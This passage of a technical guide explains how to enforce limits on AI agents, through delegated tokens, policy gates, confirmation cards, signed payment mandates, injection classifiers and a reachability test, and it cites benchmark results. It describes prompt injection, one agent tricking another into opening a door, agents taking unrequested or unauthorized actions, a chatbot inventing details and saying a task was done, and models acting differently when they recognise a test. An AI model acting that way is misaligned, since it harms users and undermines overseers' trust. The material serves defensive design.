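Tools with fixed arguments can also get the customer number from the sign-in. Google's *AuthServices* describes "authenticated parameters", which replace an argument of a tool call with a value from the user's verified sign-in token. Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* gives an example in which the software fills in both the user and the user's company. The model can still choose which month's orders to look up, but it can't choose whose orders to look up.

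This makes sure that the tool asks about the right person. The service account behind it can still read everyone's data, so a bug in the tool can expose other customers. A stricter design gives the agent a credential with only the user's own permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the standard method, called token exchange:

1. An employee signs in, and the company's identity system issues a signed token that identifies them.
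2. The agent's software exchanges this for a second token, which records who is acting for whom and can be valid for just one system, such as the order database.
3. The software attaches the second token to each tool call. The model never receives it, so it can't reveal it in a reply.
4. The order database checks the token and applies the employee's permissions.

The second token should expire soon. It lasts an hour in an example from LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to models and tools. A short lifetime would have limited the problem with GitHub access in Beede's tests, as long as the identity system stopped issuing new tokens once the user disconnected the service. The issuer can also tie a token to the program that requested it, so a stolen copy won't work elsewhere.

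Some database products now support this approach. Actian's tool server runs each query as the signed-in user by default, and Oracle's *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* explains how to pass the user's identity to the database so that it can filter rows and record the user in the audit log. Recording the user is another advantage over a service account, which makes every action appear to come from the chatbot.

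Sometimes there are no user credentials to pass on. Shoppers usually have no account in the warehouse system, and an agent that sends reminders at night may have no signed-in user. Someone then has to define an account with only the permissions that job needs.

Agents can also hand work to other agents. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe tokens whose permissions the holder can narrow but never widen before passing them on. But some systems rely on a model to choose the initial permissions, and cryptography can't correct a choice that was too broad. Withdrawing permission is also complicated, because another agent may still be working on the task or may have kept a copy of data the user can no longer open.

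### Rules in a policy engine

An employee's credentials may still cover more than a particular task needs. Suppose a manager who can read 30 engineering projects asks an agent to summarize the open problems in one of them. With the manager's credentials, the agent can read all 30. Companies can set narrower limits for the agent by using a *policy engine* in an enforcement gate. A policy engine is ordinary software that applies written rules to decide whether to allow a request.

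Cedar is a language for such rules. For the refund assistant, one could look like this:

```
permit (
    principal == Agent::"refund_assistant",
    action == Action::"readOrder",
    resource
) when {
    resource.owner == context.customer
};
```

The assistant may read an order if the current customer owns it. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits. Here too, the customer's identity (`context.customer`) has to come from the session.

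In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) at the software company Redpanda Data describe a gate they built around Cedar that filters both requests and results. The owner of the data sets the maximum access, and whoever builds an agent can reduce that access but not extend it. The gate identifies the agent from information outside the tool call, so an agent can't claim to be a different one with broader rights. It can narrow a search before it reaches the database, then remove records or hide fields before the results reach the model.

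In a test of the gate, four models did 71 tasks with simulated versions of ServiceNow and the project tracker Jira, first without the gate and then with it. Their prompts contained six rules about handling data both times.

| Outcome | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt plus the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| A forbidden change went through | 5.5% | 0.0% |
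| The answer contained a protected value | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| The agent did what the user asked | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent did permitted work without a leak | 22.0% | 58.9% |

At least one of the first three failures occurred in 57.6% of trials without the gate, compared with 0.2% with it. The reduction is smaller but still large, at 41.2 percentage points, when each scenario has equal weight. The rules in the prompt did make protected values less common in answers; with no rules and no gate, 27.5% of answers contained one. But the rules barely reduced how often protected data reached the model, which happened in 55.1% of trials with no rules and no gate.

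The gate's drawbacks are harder to judge from this test. Completion fell partly because the gate was supposed to deny or hold 12 of the 71 tasks. Only five tasks were meant to pass through unchanged, so the results are weak evidence of how often the gate would interfere with ordinary work.

Some information still got out because the agent could infer hidden values from what remained in the results. In four of the 1,065 trials with the full gate, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another trial, the gate hid the email field but still let the agent search by it, and the number of matches revealed what some addresses contained.

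A simpler gate may be enough when an agent should not have a tool at all. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested three models on 200 adversarial tasks. When the prompt forbade certain tools, the models still used them in 4% to 37% of cases, depending on the model. A gate that removed those tools from the model's list and refused calls to them reduced this rate to zero and added less than two milliseconds per request.

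### When one agent asks another

An agent without a dangerous tool may still be able to get another agent to use one. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a home system with a web search agent from an outside developer and a trusted agent that controls the door lock. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the trusted agent opened the door at its request. The trusted agent made the same mistake as the compiler with the billing file, using its own permission on behalf of a requester that lacked it.

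Their system, SEAgent, uses *mandatory access control*, in which a central set of rules applies regardless of what individual programs permit. Someone first labels every agent, tool and document collection. For example, the lock tool is labeled highly sensitive and the search agent is labeled unverified. Like FORGE, SEAgent then records how information moves during a task. One of its rules blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool above the lowest sensitivity level, however many agents are in between. The request to open the door follows such a path, so SEAgent blocks it.

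On AgentDojo, 39.1% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against SEAgent. On a different benchmark, API-Bank, Ji and colleagues found that SEAgent wrongly blocked no tasks with one or two tools and 5.1% of those with three or more. With its memory component turned on, SEAgent got 68.3% of API-Bank's tool calls right, compared with 73.0% for the unprotected agent. Checking the rules took a few milliseconds. The evidence about agents misleading each other is more limited, because it consists of worked examples instead of a large test.

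The results also depend on accurate labels, which a model proposed and people corrected. Both wrongly blocked tasks involved Wikipedia, which was labeled as an unverified source. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling it as trusted, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would let a stranger's text influence sensitive actions. SEAgent also differs from Cedar and PostgreSQL's row-level security, which refuse any action that no rule allows. It permits any action that no rule forbids, so someone who adds a new kind of tool has to consider whether the existing rules cover it.

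### What the user's own agent may still do

Even if every check works, an agent can misuse any permission its user has. People are often given broad permissions because they work slowly. Suppose a support employee may open any of 50,000 customer records, since any customer might call, but opens about 60 a day. Reading all of them would take more than three working years. An agent with the same permissions, making ten lookups a second, would need less than an hour and a half.

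Millstone and colleagues point out that people also choose what to carry from one system to another. An employee may be allowed to read customer records and to email outsiders, and the company relies on that employee not to email the records' contents to outsiders. An agent can do so because a record contains a hidden instruction or because it has misunderstood its task. As Zhou and Zhang put it, access to a document need not include authority to transmit it, but most permission systems grant the two separately and don't check how one affects the other.

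A company can limit an agent to the record of the customer on the line, or to 100 records a day. It can also stop the agent from sending email outside the company after the agent has opened a customer's record. Each limit blocks some useful work. For example, an agent that can open only one record can't check whether other customers have also reported cracked jugs.

A shopper has fewer permissions to restrict. Ana is allowed to cancel her own orders, so an agent with the same permissions can cancel them too. If she writes that she's thinking of canceling her kettle order and the model treats this as a request, the cancellation passes every permission check because it comes from the right person and concerns her own order.

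## Returning to a form at the moment of commitment

A chatbot can still require customers to press a button before the shop acts, as the old order page did. The customer speaks freely, the model turns the conversation into a structured request, and ordinary software displays the request as a small form that the customer can correct, approve or close. Ana, who wrote only that she was thinking of canceling her kettle order, would have seen this form and closed it.

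### A refund, from sentence to click

For the blender with the cracked jug, this hybrid could work as follows:

1. Ana describes the problem in her own words, and the model asks for whatever is missing.
2. The model calls a tool named `draft_refund` with the order, the reason, the share and the payout method. It has no tool that pays.
3. The shop's server runs its checks, calculates the amount and stores the draft under Ana's customer number, which it takes from her session.
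4. The application's own code fetches the draft from the server and draws a card: blender, damaged, $40, to the card ending in 4242. The reason and the payout method are menus. The buttons are "Refund $40" and "Don't refund".
5. If Ana switches to store credit, her browser sends the change straight to the server, which saves a new version of the draft and returns it for display.
6. Ana presses "Refund $40". Her browser sends the draft's number and version to the server, which repeats its checks, pays once and closes the draft.
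7. The server reports the result to the model, which tells Ana when to expect the money.

The application's code has to draw the card from the server's record, and the server has to receive the click from the browser. If the model wrote the card, it could show $40 for a $10 draft, and if the model reported the click, it could report one that never happened. The version number is there in case the model revises the draft while Ana is reading it. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, recommend displaying the exact action that will run and checking again if its arguments change after the review.

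An agent that operates Ana's browser could press the button itself, so she has to give her approval somewhere the agent can't reach, such as an app on her phone.

The click protects Ana from a misunderstanding, but the shop still needs all of its server-side checks, because a customer who wants an undeserved refund will press the button too.

### Converso, where the model held the button

In *Converso*, Demarco, Fanelli and colleagues described an early system of this kind, a 2024 chatbot framework built on "conversational forms". Once the model recognizes what the user wants, software activates the matching form, switches off the others and tracks the empty fields. The model asks for each missing value. At the end, the model, rather than the software, presents a summary and handles the user's confirmation.

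The researchers compared this with an ordinary tool-calling chatbot on 400 simulated tasks, with GPT-3.5 playing both the chatbot and the user. A task counted as complete if the chatbot called the right tool with the right inputs. Forms raised the completion rate from 75.7% to 92.5%. The gain was largest for online purchases, which had the most fields, where the rate rose from 55% to 96.25%. Without a form, the chatbot often made up details the user hadn't mentioned. Given only the title of a calendar event, it invented a description, booked all of the current day and said the event was ready.

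Current models are much better at noticing missing details, so the gain would probably be smaller today. A better model wouldn't fix the confirmation step, though. Converso instructs the model to list the collected details, ask whether they are right and, if the user agrees, call the tool again with `confirm=True`. The model both writes the summary and decides whether the user said yes, so the confirmation is a soft constraint. The software already held the details and could have displayed them beside a real button.

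### Structured questions in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that connects AI applications to tools on other companies' servers. One of its extensions, MCP Apps, lets a server supply an interface, with buttons and pickers, that appears inside the chat. Another MCP feature, *elicitation*, lets a server send the user a structured question during a tool call.

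According to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the server sends a message and a list of fields, each of which holds text, a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. The client, which is the application the user has open, turns the fields into a form. It must make clear which server is asking and let the user change the answers before sending them. The reply is "accept", "decline" or "cancel". "Cancel" means the user closed the form without choosing, so closing it doesn't count as a decision.

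Since July 2026, the server no longer has to hold a connection open while it waits for the user. It answers the tool call with an "input required" result, and the client repeats the call with the user's answers attached. In the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), a product manager at the database company Supabase welcomes this change. The company wants its tools to confirm with the user before they create a project that costs money or run a query that would delete data.

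The standard forbids servers to ask for secrets such as passwords and payment details in an ordinary elicitation form, because the answers pass through the client. The server instead sends a link to its own web page, and the client must display the site's domain and get the user's consent before opening it. The user types the secret on that page, so it never enters the model's input. An "accept" response to the link means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server must check separately whether the user finished. Agent Client Protocol, a related standard, also requires the client to open the link where no language model can inspect the page or what the user types.

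MCP leaves the design of the form to the client. A shop whose tools run inside another company's chat application therefore can't be sure that a person, rather than the application's model, filled in and accepted the form. For a large refund, the shop could send the customer a link to a confirmation page on its own site, where the click goes directly to the shop's server.

### Signed purchase mandates

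Payments raise the same problem between companies that may never have dealt with each other. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* explains that payment systems assume a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. When a shopping agent places the order, the merchant receives only a request from someone else's software. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to give merchants and payment companies a signed record of what the buyer approved. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, is now developing it further.

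AP2 calls this record a *mandate*. The shopping agent drafts it, and a "Trusted Surface" displays it to the user and obtains the signature. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* allows merchants and payment processors to use language models in their communications, but the Trusted Surface must not use one for anything. A Checkout Mandate tells the merchant what the user is buying, and a Payment Mandate authorizes the payment. AP2's *Payment Mandate* gives an example with these fields:

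| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `vct` | `mandate.payment.1` | Type of mandate and version |
| `transaction_id` | A hash | Fingerprint of the checkout that the merchant signed |
| `payee` | Demo Merchant | Who gets the money |
| `payment_amount` | 19900, USD | $199.00, in cents |
| `payment_instrument` | Card ending in 4242 | What the user pays with |

A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and any change to the document changes the code. The signature proves that the holder of the signing key approved exactly these values and that nobody has altered them since. Because the mandate includes the hash of the merchant's checkout, nobody can reuse the approval for a different cart. The merchant has signed that checkout too, so the merchant can't later deny offering that price.

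A user who is present approves the finished purchase and signs it with their own key. A user who will be absent approves limits beforehand, for instance to buy a pair of shoes only if the price drops below $100, and the agent later signs the purchase with its own key. In the $199 example, the user was absent. The limits allowed a purchase of up to $200, only from Demo Merchant, within one hour, and the agent signed 13 seconds after they took effect. Checking the signed purchase against those limits shows that it was within them, but not that the user ever saw the price.

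A signature cannot prove that the user read the screen or that everyone understood the limits in the same way. AP2 defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, yet one of its examples sets it at 100.50. The writer presumably meant dollars, but a program that followed the definition would either reject the limit or cap the purchase at about one dollar.

AP2 also notes that when the user is present, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this exchange. The agent finds the goods and fills the cart, and the user pays on a web page.

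### The text box below the picker

As with the delivery-speed picker, the text box stays open below Ana's refund card, so she can ignore the card and type "yes, go ahead, but send it to my new account". If the model has a tool that pays refunds, her message may trigger a payment that no card has shown her, and the card hasn't blocked any of the actions that the text box reopened. If the model can only write drafts, her message can at most produce a new draft, which she then sees on a new card.

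The model might still write "Your refund is on its way" above a button that Ana hasn't pressed. The shop can have code print "Not refunded yet" on the card, based on the server's record. This is better than locking the text box until she decides, which would stop her from asking whether store credit expires.

### Forms that the model designs

A developer has to design a refund card in advance, but a model can generate a form to suit the conversation. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways for an agent to get missing details from a user: free-text questions, web forms that the agent generates, and a free choice between the two. It tests them with 14 pairings of an agent model and a simulated user, on software repair, travel planning, customer service and web navigation.

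Agents completed more tasks with text alone than with forms alone in 11 of the 14 pairings in the results table, and having both was best or joint best in seven. (These counts are nine and eight in the paper's text.) In customer service, agents completed about a third of the tasks whether they had text, forms or both. But forms scored highest in ten pairings for how well they suited the simulated users' stated preferences.

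The choice of channel mattered much less than the missing information. On the repair tasks, an agent given the full description at the start scored 2.3 to 10.6 times as high as it did with free-text questions.

Simulated users don't get bored or misread a menu, so these results are weak evidence about how much effort real users would need. The study also tested forms only as a way to collect details. A generated form is reasonable for that purpose, since the worst outcome is a confusing question. It is a poor choice for the final confirmation, because the model would then be generating the card the user is asked to approve.

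### Approving without reading

The main objection to confirmation screens is that people click through them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", in which people who approve one action after another stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Most measurements of this come from coding agents, which may ask for permission dozens of times in an afternoon.

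Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably harmless and a careful reader would have approved them too. In a controlled test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, which is more worrying than the approval rate. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

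The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Each met only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Anthropic also published the figures to explain why an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands, would replace most of the prompts. Even so, the measured refusal rate was only 13.6%, so the true rate could be much higher and the prompts would still not be a reliable safeguard.

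Some users stop reading the prompts because they contain so little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

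People outside the software industry also approve many actions they didn't request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 of them supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of those seven. They were selective, with 88% allowing a call to the airport to confirm a flight and only 21% allowing a public post about the trip. Some approvals may have been deliberate, because a person can welcome a $12 travel insurance policy they didn't ask for.

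### Few, specific and hard to undo

The usual reply is that a system should ask rarely, only before actions that can't be reversed, and should describe exactly what will happen.

Asking less often is not enough. Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They got 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, and the assistant carried out more such actions overall. They also didn't reliably spend less total time on permissions, including writing the rules. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Perhaps they trusted the remaining prompts more after writing the rules themselves. Yan recruited some of this group separately, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

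The evidence for making prompts specific is better. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers make 960 approval decisions, and each group of 20 saw a different kind of prompt. In one scenario, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor, which sounds harmless. The most informative prompt states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

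| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The improvement from the third row to the fourth could be due to chance, but the overall trend is clear. Decisions also took twice as long, and participants rated the work as considerably more demanding. Even with the best prompt, they approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, which would keep anyone alert. Real reviewers might see one bad request in a thousand and would probably miss more.

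The system should never ask a person to decide something that a written rule can settle. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that refuses forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest, which it sorts by how reversible they are and how much damage a mistake would do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from the action.

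The shop refuses a request to pay a stranger's bank account, without showing a confirmation card. Looking up a parcel needs no approval, and neither does adding a kettle to the cart, since the customer can remove it. The shop can also make some actions reversible by delaying them. If it holds each cancellation for 30 minutes and shows an "Undo" button, it can skip the confirmation, although every canceled parcel then stays in the queue half an hour longer. A refund to a payment card is hard to reverse, so the shop still asks for confirmation.

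A shopper may see that card once a year, and it concerns the shopper's own $40. None of these studies tested people in that position. The old page required the same click, so the shop loses nothing by keeping it. The shop's support staff are more like the coders. An employee who serves 60 customers a day and gets five prompts for each will click 300 times. If the agent asks only about refunds, and one customer in six wants a refund, the employee gets ten prompts a day and has time to read them.

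## Relying on the model, and testing whether a constraint is hard

Ana's click on a card confirms that she wants a refund, but someone still has to decide whether she should get one. That may mean judging whether a scratch counts as damage, or whether a regular customer who missed the deadline by a day should get an exception. No menu or database lookup can make these judgments, so companies leave them to the model. They also give the model rules that code could enforce, because a sentence in its instructions takes a minute to write, while a server-side check may take weeks.

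### Rules in the system prompt

The *system prompt* is the text that a developer places before every conversation. A shop might write, "Offer store credit to regular customers whose parcels arrive more than a week late." This instruction makes the model more likely to follow the rule in its replies. A manager can change it without a programmer, and it covers situations that nobody listed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's published account of its tests on the model, shows how much a written rule can help. OpenAI gave agents tasks in realistic workplace applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions that made mistakes more likely. It ran the tests with and without a written policy on when to get the user's approval.

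| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, without and with the policy | GPT-6 Astra, without and with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8%, 8.0% | 3.4%, 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0%, 7.4% | 6.8%, 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1%, 8.8% | 4.3%, 4.5% |

The policy cut the older model's unauthorized transactions by about four fifths. Astra had less to gain and did better without the policy than the older model did with it. OpenAI deliberately made these tasks difficult, so ordinary work should produce fewer failures. Still, 4.3% is a high rate of unauthorized payments from a model that had the policy in its input.

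System prompts can also improve what a model writes. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model responded appropriately throughout 60% of long test conversations about suicide and self-harm when it had no system prompt, and 94% when it had the one from Anthropic's chat service. In a separate test, the model refused 0.34% of harmless requests with that system prompt and 0% without it.

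### Training a model to rank its instructions

A rule in the system prompt is worth little if a customer can cancel it by writing that the rules have changed. Developers therefore train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks text by its source. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and a third party's text, such as the courier's note, has no authority at all. The training works roughly like this:

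1. The developer collects conversations in which a lower-ranked text contradicts a higher-ranked one. In one, the shop forbids late refunds and a customer claims to be a supervisor who allows them.
2. The model writes a reply or a tool call.
3. A grader scores whether the model followed the higher-ranked instruction and still did the legitimate part of the task.
4. Training adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.
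5. An automated attacker looks for conflicts that the improved model still gets wrong, and these go into the next round.

The grader also has to score the legitimate task, because otherwise a model could resist every injection by ignoring every document. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini to ignore injections from an automated attacker and carry out the user's original request, and found no significant loss on normal tasks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to find vulnerabilities to injection, because the company's latest models had already mastered the commonly used tests.

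The ranking exists only in what the model has learned, so it is a soft constraint no matter how thorough the training is. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Classifiers before and after the model

A *classifier* is a model that sorts text into categories. It might give the courier's note a score of 0.93 for "probably contains an injected instruction", and ordinary code then blocks anything that scores above a threshold. An input classifier checks text before the main model acts on it, while an output classifier checks the main model's reply or tool call.

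Anthropic's coding agent uses both in its automatic mode. One classifier checks the results of tool calls for injected instructions, and another blocks tool calls that look dangerous. An attack has to get past both, so if each missed one attack in ten and the misses were unrelated, one attack in a hundred would get through. But the two classifiers may well miss some of the same attacks, so the true share is probably between one in a hundred and one in ten.

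Large companies combine classifiers with harder measures. Google also removes suspicious links and asks users to confirm some actions. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists Microsoft's hardened system prompts, attack detection and FIDES, a design that controls information flow deterministically.

Soft safeguards can also interfere with each other. Claude Fable 5.1 has a classifier that sends requests about cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In one injection test on coding tasks, the older model answered 95% of the requests, and every successful attack was against it. A safeguard against one kind of misuse had sent requests to a model more vulnerable to injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

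### Injection rates in late 2026

The security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of about 1,800 injection attacks, selected from public competitions. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and operating a computer. The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Maker | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
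| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |

The rate for Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with a single attempt. The figures for the OpenAI models come from OpenAI's card and the others from Anthropic's, and the test conditions differed slightly. For example, Astra had its safeguards on, while the Claude models ran without protections specific to injection. Anthropic reports rates between 24% and 53% for most other companies' models.

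These figures date from early September. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out in November, so the best current models may have lower rates.

In OpenAI's own tests, Astra failed against 0.21% of indirect attacks and 0.01% of direct ones, counted per query. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that another model of the same generation failed against 2.87% of indirect attacks, about 14 times Astra's rate, so a company should check the figure for the exact model it uses.

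Attack success rates also depend heavily on the attacker. Anthropic's card includes a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. When Opus 5 reasoned before acting, 2.68% of attempts against it succeeded. A tougher version of the test on the same scenarios raised this to 90.93%, and an input classifier lowered it to 18.21%. Anthropic regards the tougher version as a stress test, because real attackers know less about their target and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Attackers who can adapt to a defense tend to get past it eventually. Dziemian (2026) reports that none of 13 leading models in a Gray Swan competition was immune.

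### Why a rate is not a bound

Suppose each attempt to make the refund assistant break a rule succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1% and n = 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.995%, and the expected number of successes is ten. Even at p = 0.01%, Astra's failure rate for direct attacks, the chance is 63%. To keep it below 1%, p would have to be about one in a million.

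Most shops will never face 10,000 attempts. With 50 attempts in a year and p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success is 4.9%, and if the worst outcome is one undeserved $40 refund, the shop can ignore the risk. The risk matters more if a single success can empty an account or expose every customer's address, or if someone automates the attempts. With a hard constraint, the shop doesn't have to estimate how many attempts it will face.

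A test without any failures doesn't show that p is zero either. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of N trials without a failure is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible at the usual 95% confidence level:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3 / N

A hundred trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million trials without a failure.

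Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its automatic safeguards in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each, and no attack succeeded. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 0.27%. But attempts at the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, ten attempts would provide no more information than one, so N would be only 110 and the bound would be 2.7%.

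### When attempts are not independent

Differences between scenarios can make the formula overestimate the risk. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts were independent, a 4.7% rate would rise to 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. Attacks probably succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. If they always succeeded in 5% of scenarios and never in the rest, the rate would stay at 5% however many attempts the attacker made.

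The formula can also be too optimistic, because people copy what works. Every customer is talking to the same model, so a message that succeeds in one conversation will often succeed in another. Once someone posts such a message online, the next thousand attempts may be copies of it. The average success rate across many different attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how often attacks will succeed in the month after one of them becomes popular.

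Both formulas also hold only if the test resembles real use. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the figure was 4.8%, but Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and now ran the tests with Anthropic's standard classifiers on.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of Anthropic's behavior audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity showed that awareness of being tested had shaped one of its choices. Those audits cover behavior in general, and cheema objects that Anthropic did little to estimate how much this awareness changed the results.

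### Replacing the model

Anyone can find out whether a constraint is hard without measuring the model at all:

1. Describe the forbidden state in terms of records, for example "the shop has refunded an order to someone who didn't place it".
2. Replace the model with a component that may emit any call the schema allows, in any order and any number of times.
3. Work out whether some series of calls leads to the forbidden state.

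If one does, the constraint is soft, however rarely the real model would make those calls. If none does, the constraint is hard.

In symbols, let s₀ be the starting state, T the set of calls that the schema allows, and next(s, c) the state after the software has handled call c. A refused call leaves the state unchanged. The reachable set contains s₀, and whenever it contains a state s, it also contains next(s, c) for every call c in T. If B is the set of forbidden states, the constraint is hard when

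Reachable ∩ B = ∅

A customer's click also changes the state, but the component can't produce one.

Every other model in the system, including any classifier, should also be treated as a component that may return any output. For example, a model that judges whether the customer agreed may always answer yes. Prompt injection needs no separate analysis, because this assumption already covers every call that a hidden instruction could cause.

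Applied to Meta's support tool, this exercise would have exposed the missing address check behind the Instagram breach.

### The refund assistant, one safeguard at a time

The table applies the test to a conversation with Ana, who has signed in. It starts with the first version of the refund tool and the server's two original checks, that the order exists and that the refund is no more than the order's price. Each row keeps the safeguards from the rows above.

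| Safeguard added | What the component can still do |
|---|---|
| None | Refund any order in the shop to any account, late or repeatedly |
| System prompt, instruction hierarchy and classifiers | The same |
| Schema with listed shares and payout methods | Refund any order to its original card or as store credit, late or repeatedly |
| Server checks that the order is Ana's | Refund Ana's orders, late or repeatedly |
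| Server checks the delivery date | Refund Ana's recent orders repeatedly |
| Server keeps total refunds within the price | Refund each of Ana's recent orders up to its price, even if she didn't ask |
| Model can only draft refunds, and Ana must click | Draft refunds on her recent orders, which the shop pays only if she approves |

The second row doesn't change the worst case, although in practice it might prevent nearly all of the bad refunds. By the sixth row, the component can cost the shop at most $65 in this conversation, the price of Ana's two orders.

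Ana can still approve a refund that she doesn't deserve, because the server has no record of the jug's condition to check.

The component can also write anything in the chat, including a false return deadline, unless the shop uses templates or quotations for its policies. It can produce thousands of drafts, which a limit per customer would prevent.

The narrow schema allows so few calls that a program can try them all. The reason given for a refund doesn't affect the money, which leaves 2 orders × 2 shares × 2 payout methods = 8 calls. There are 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five calls, including those that refund a quarter of the same order five times. A programmer can run every sequence against a copy of the server, and should also send some calls at the same time, because the concert ticket limit failed only when two calls overlapped.

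With free-text arguments, a program can test only a sample of the possible calls. Testing a sample can reveal a call that breaks the rule, but if none does, the result is again only an estimate of how often calls break it. Someone then has to show from the server's code that no call can break the rule.

The test also depends on a complete list of tools. If another team later gives the assistant a tool for editing customer records, the assistant might be able to replace Ana's card number before paying a refund to "the original card". The shop needs to repeat the test whenever it adds a tool or changes the server.

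### Where each approach fits

| Kind of rule or task | Example | What suits it |
|---|---|---|
| The records settle it | No refund more than 30 days after delivery | Server-side check |
| It needs judgment | Whether a scratch counts as damage | A model or employee decides, within a limit that code enforces |
| Nobody can list the actions beforehand | Find and fix a software bug | A sandbox with narrow permissions, and soft constraints inside it |

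There is little reason to leave the first kind to the model. The purchasing projects showed that accurate directives can work almost as well as an enforcement gate, but software that can produce those directives already has the information it needs to refuse the call. Stating the deadline in the system prompt is still useful, because the model can then explain it to the customer before trying a refund that the server will reject.

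Rules that need judgment depend on soft constraints, whether a model or a person applies them, but code can still limit the damage from mistakes. The shop might let the model grant exceptions worth up to $10 per customer per year and pass everything else to an employee. The model will make some poor decisions, but no customer can gain more than $10 a year from them.

The replacement test is discouraging for open-ended work, because a component with a command line can do anything its account permits. The sandbox boundary is the hard constraint, and what happens inside it depends on the model. Strict separation from untrusted text reduced the number of completed tasks in some AgentDojo tests, and constant approval prompts are unreliable because users tire of them. Improvements in models therefore matter most here. A drop from 27.0% to 8.5% within 15 attempts makes a coding agent considerably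 safer, although a payment system would need other checks at either rate.

### The cost of refusing legitimate requests

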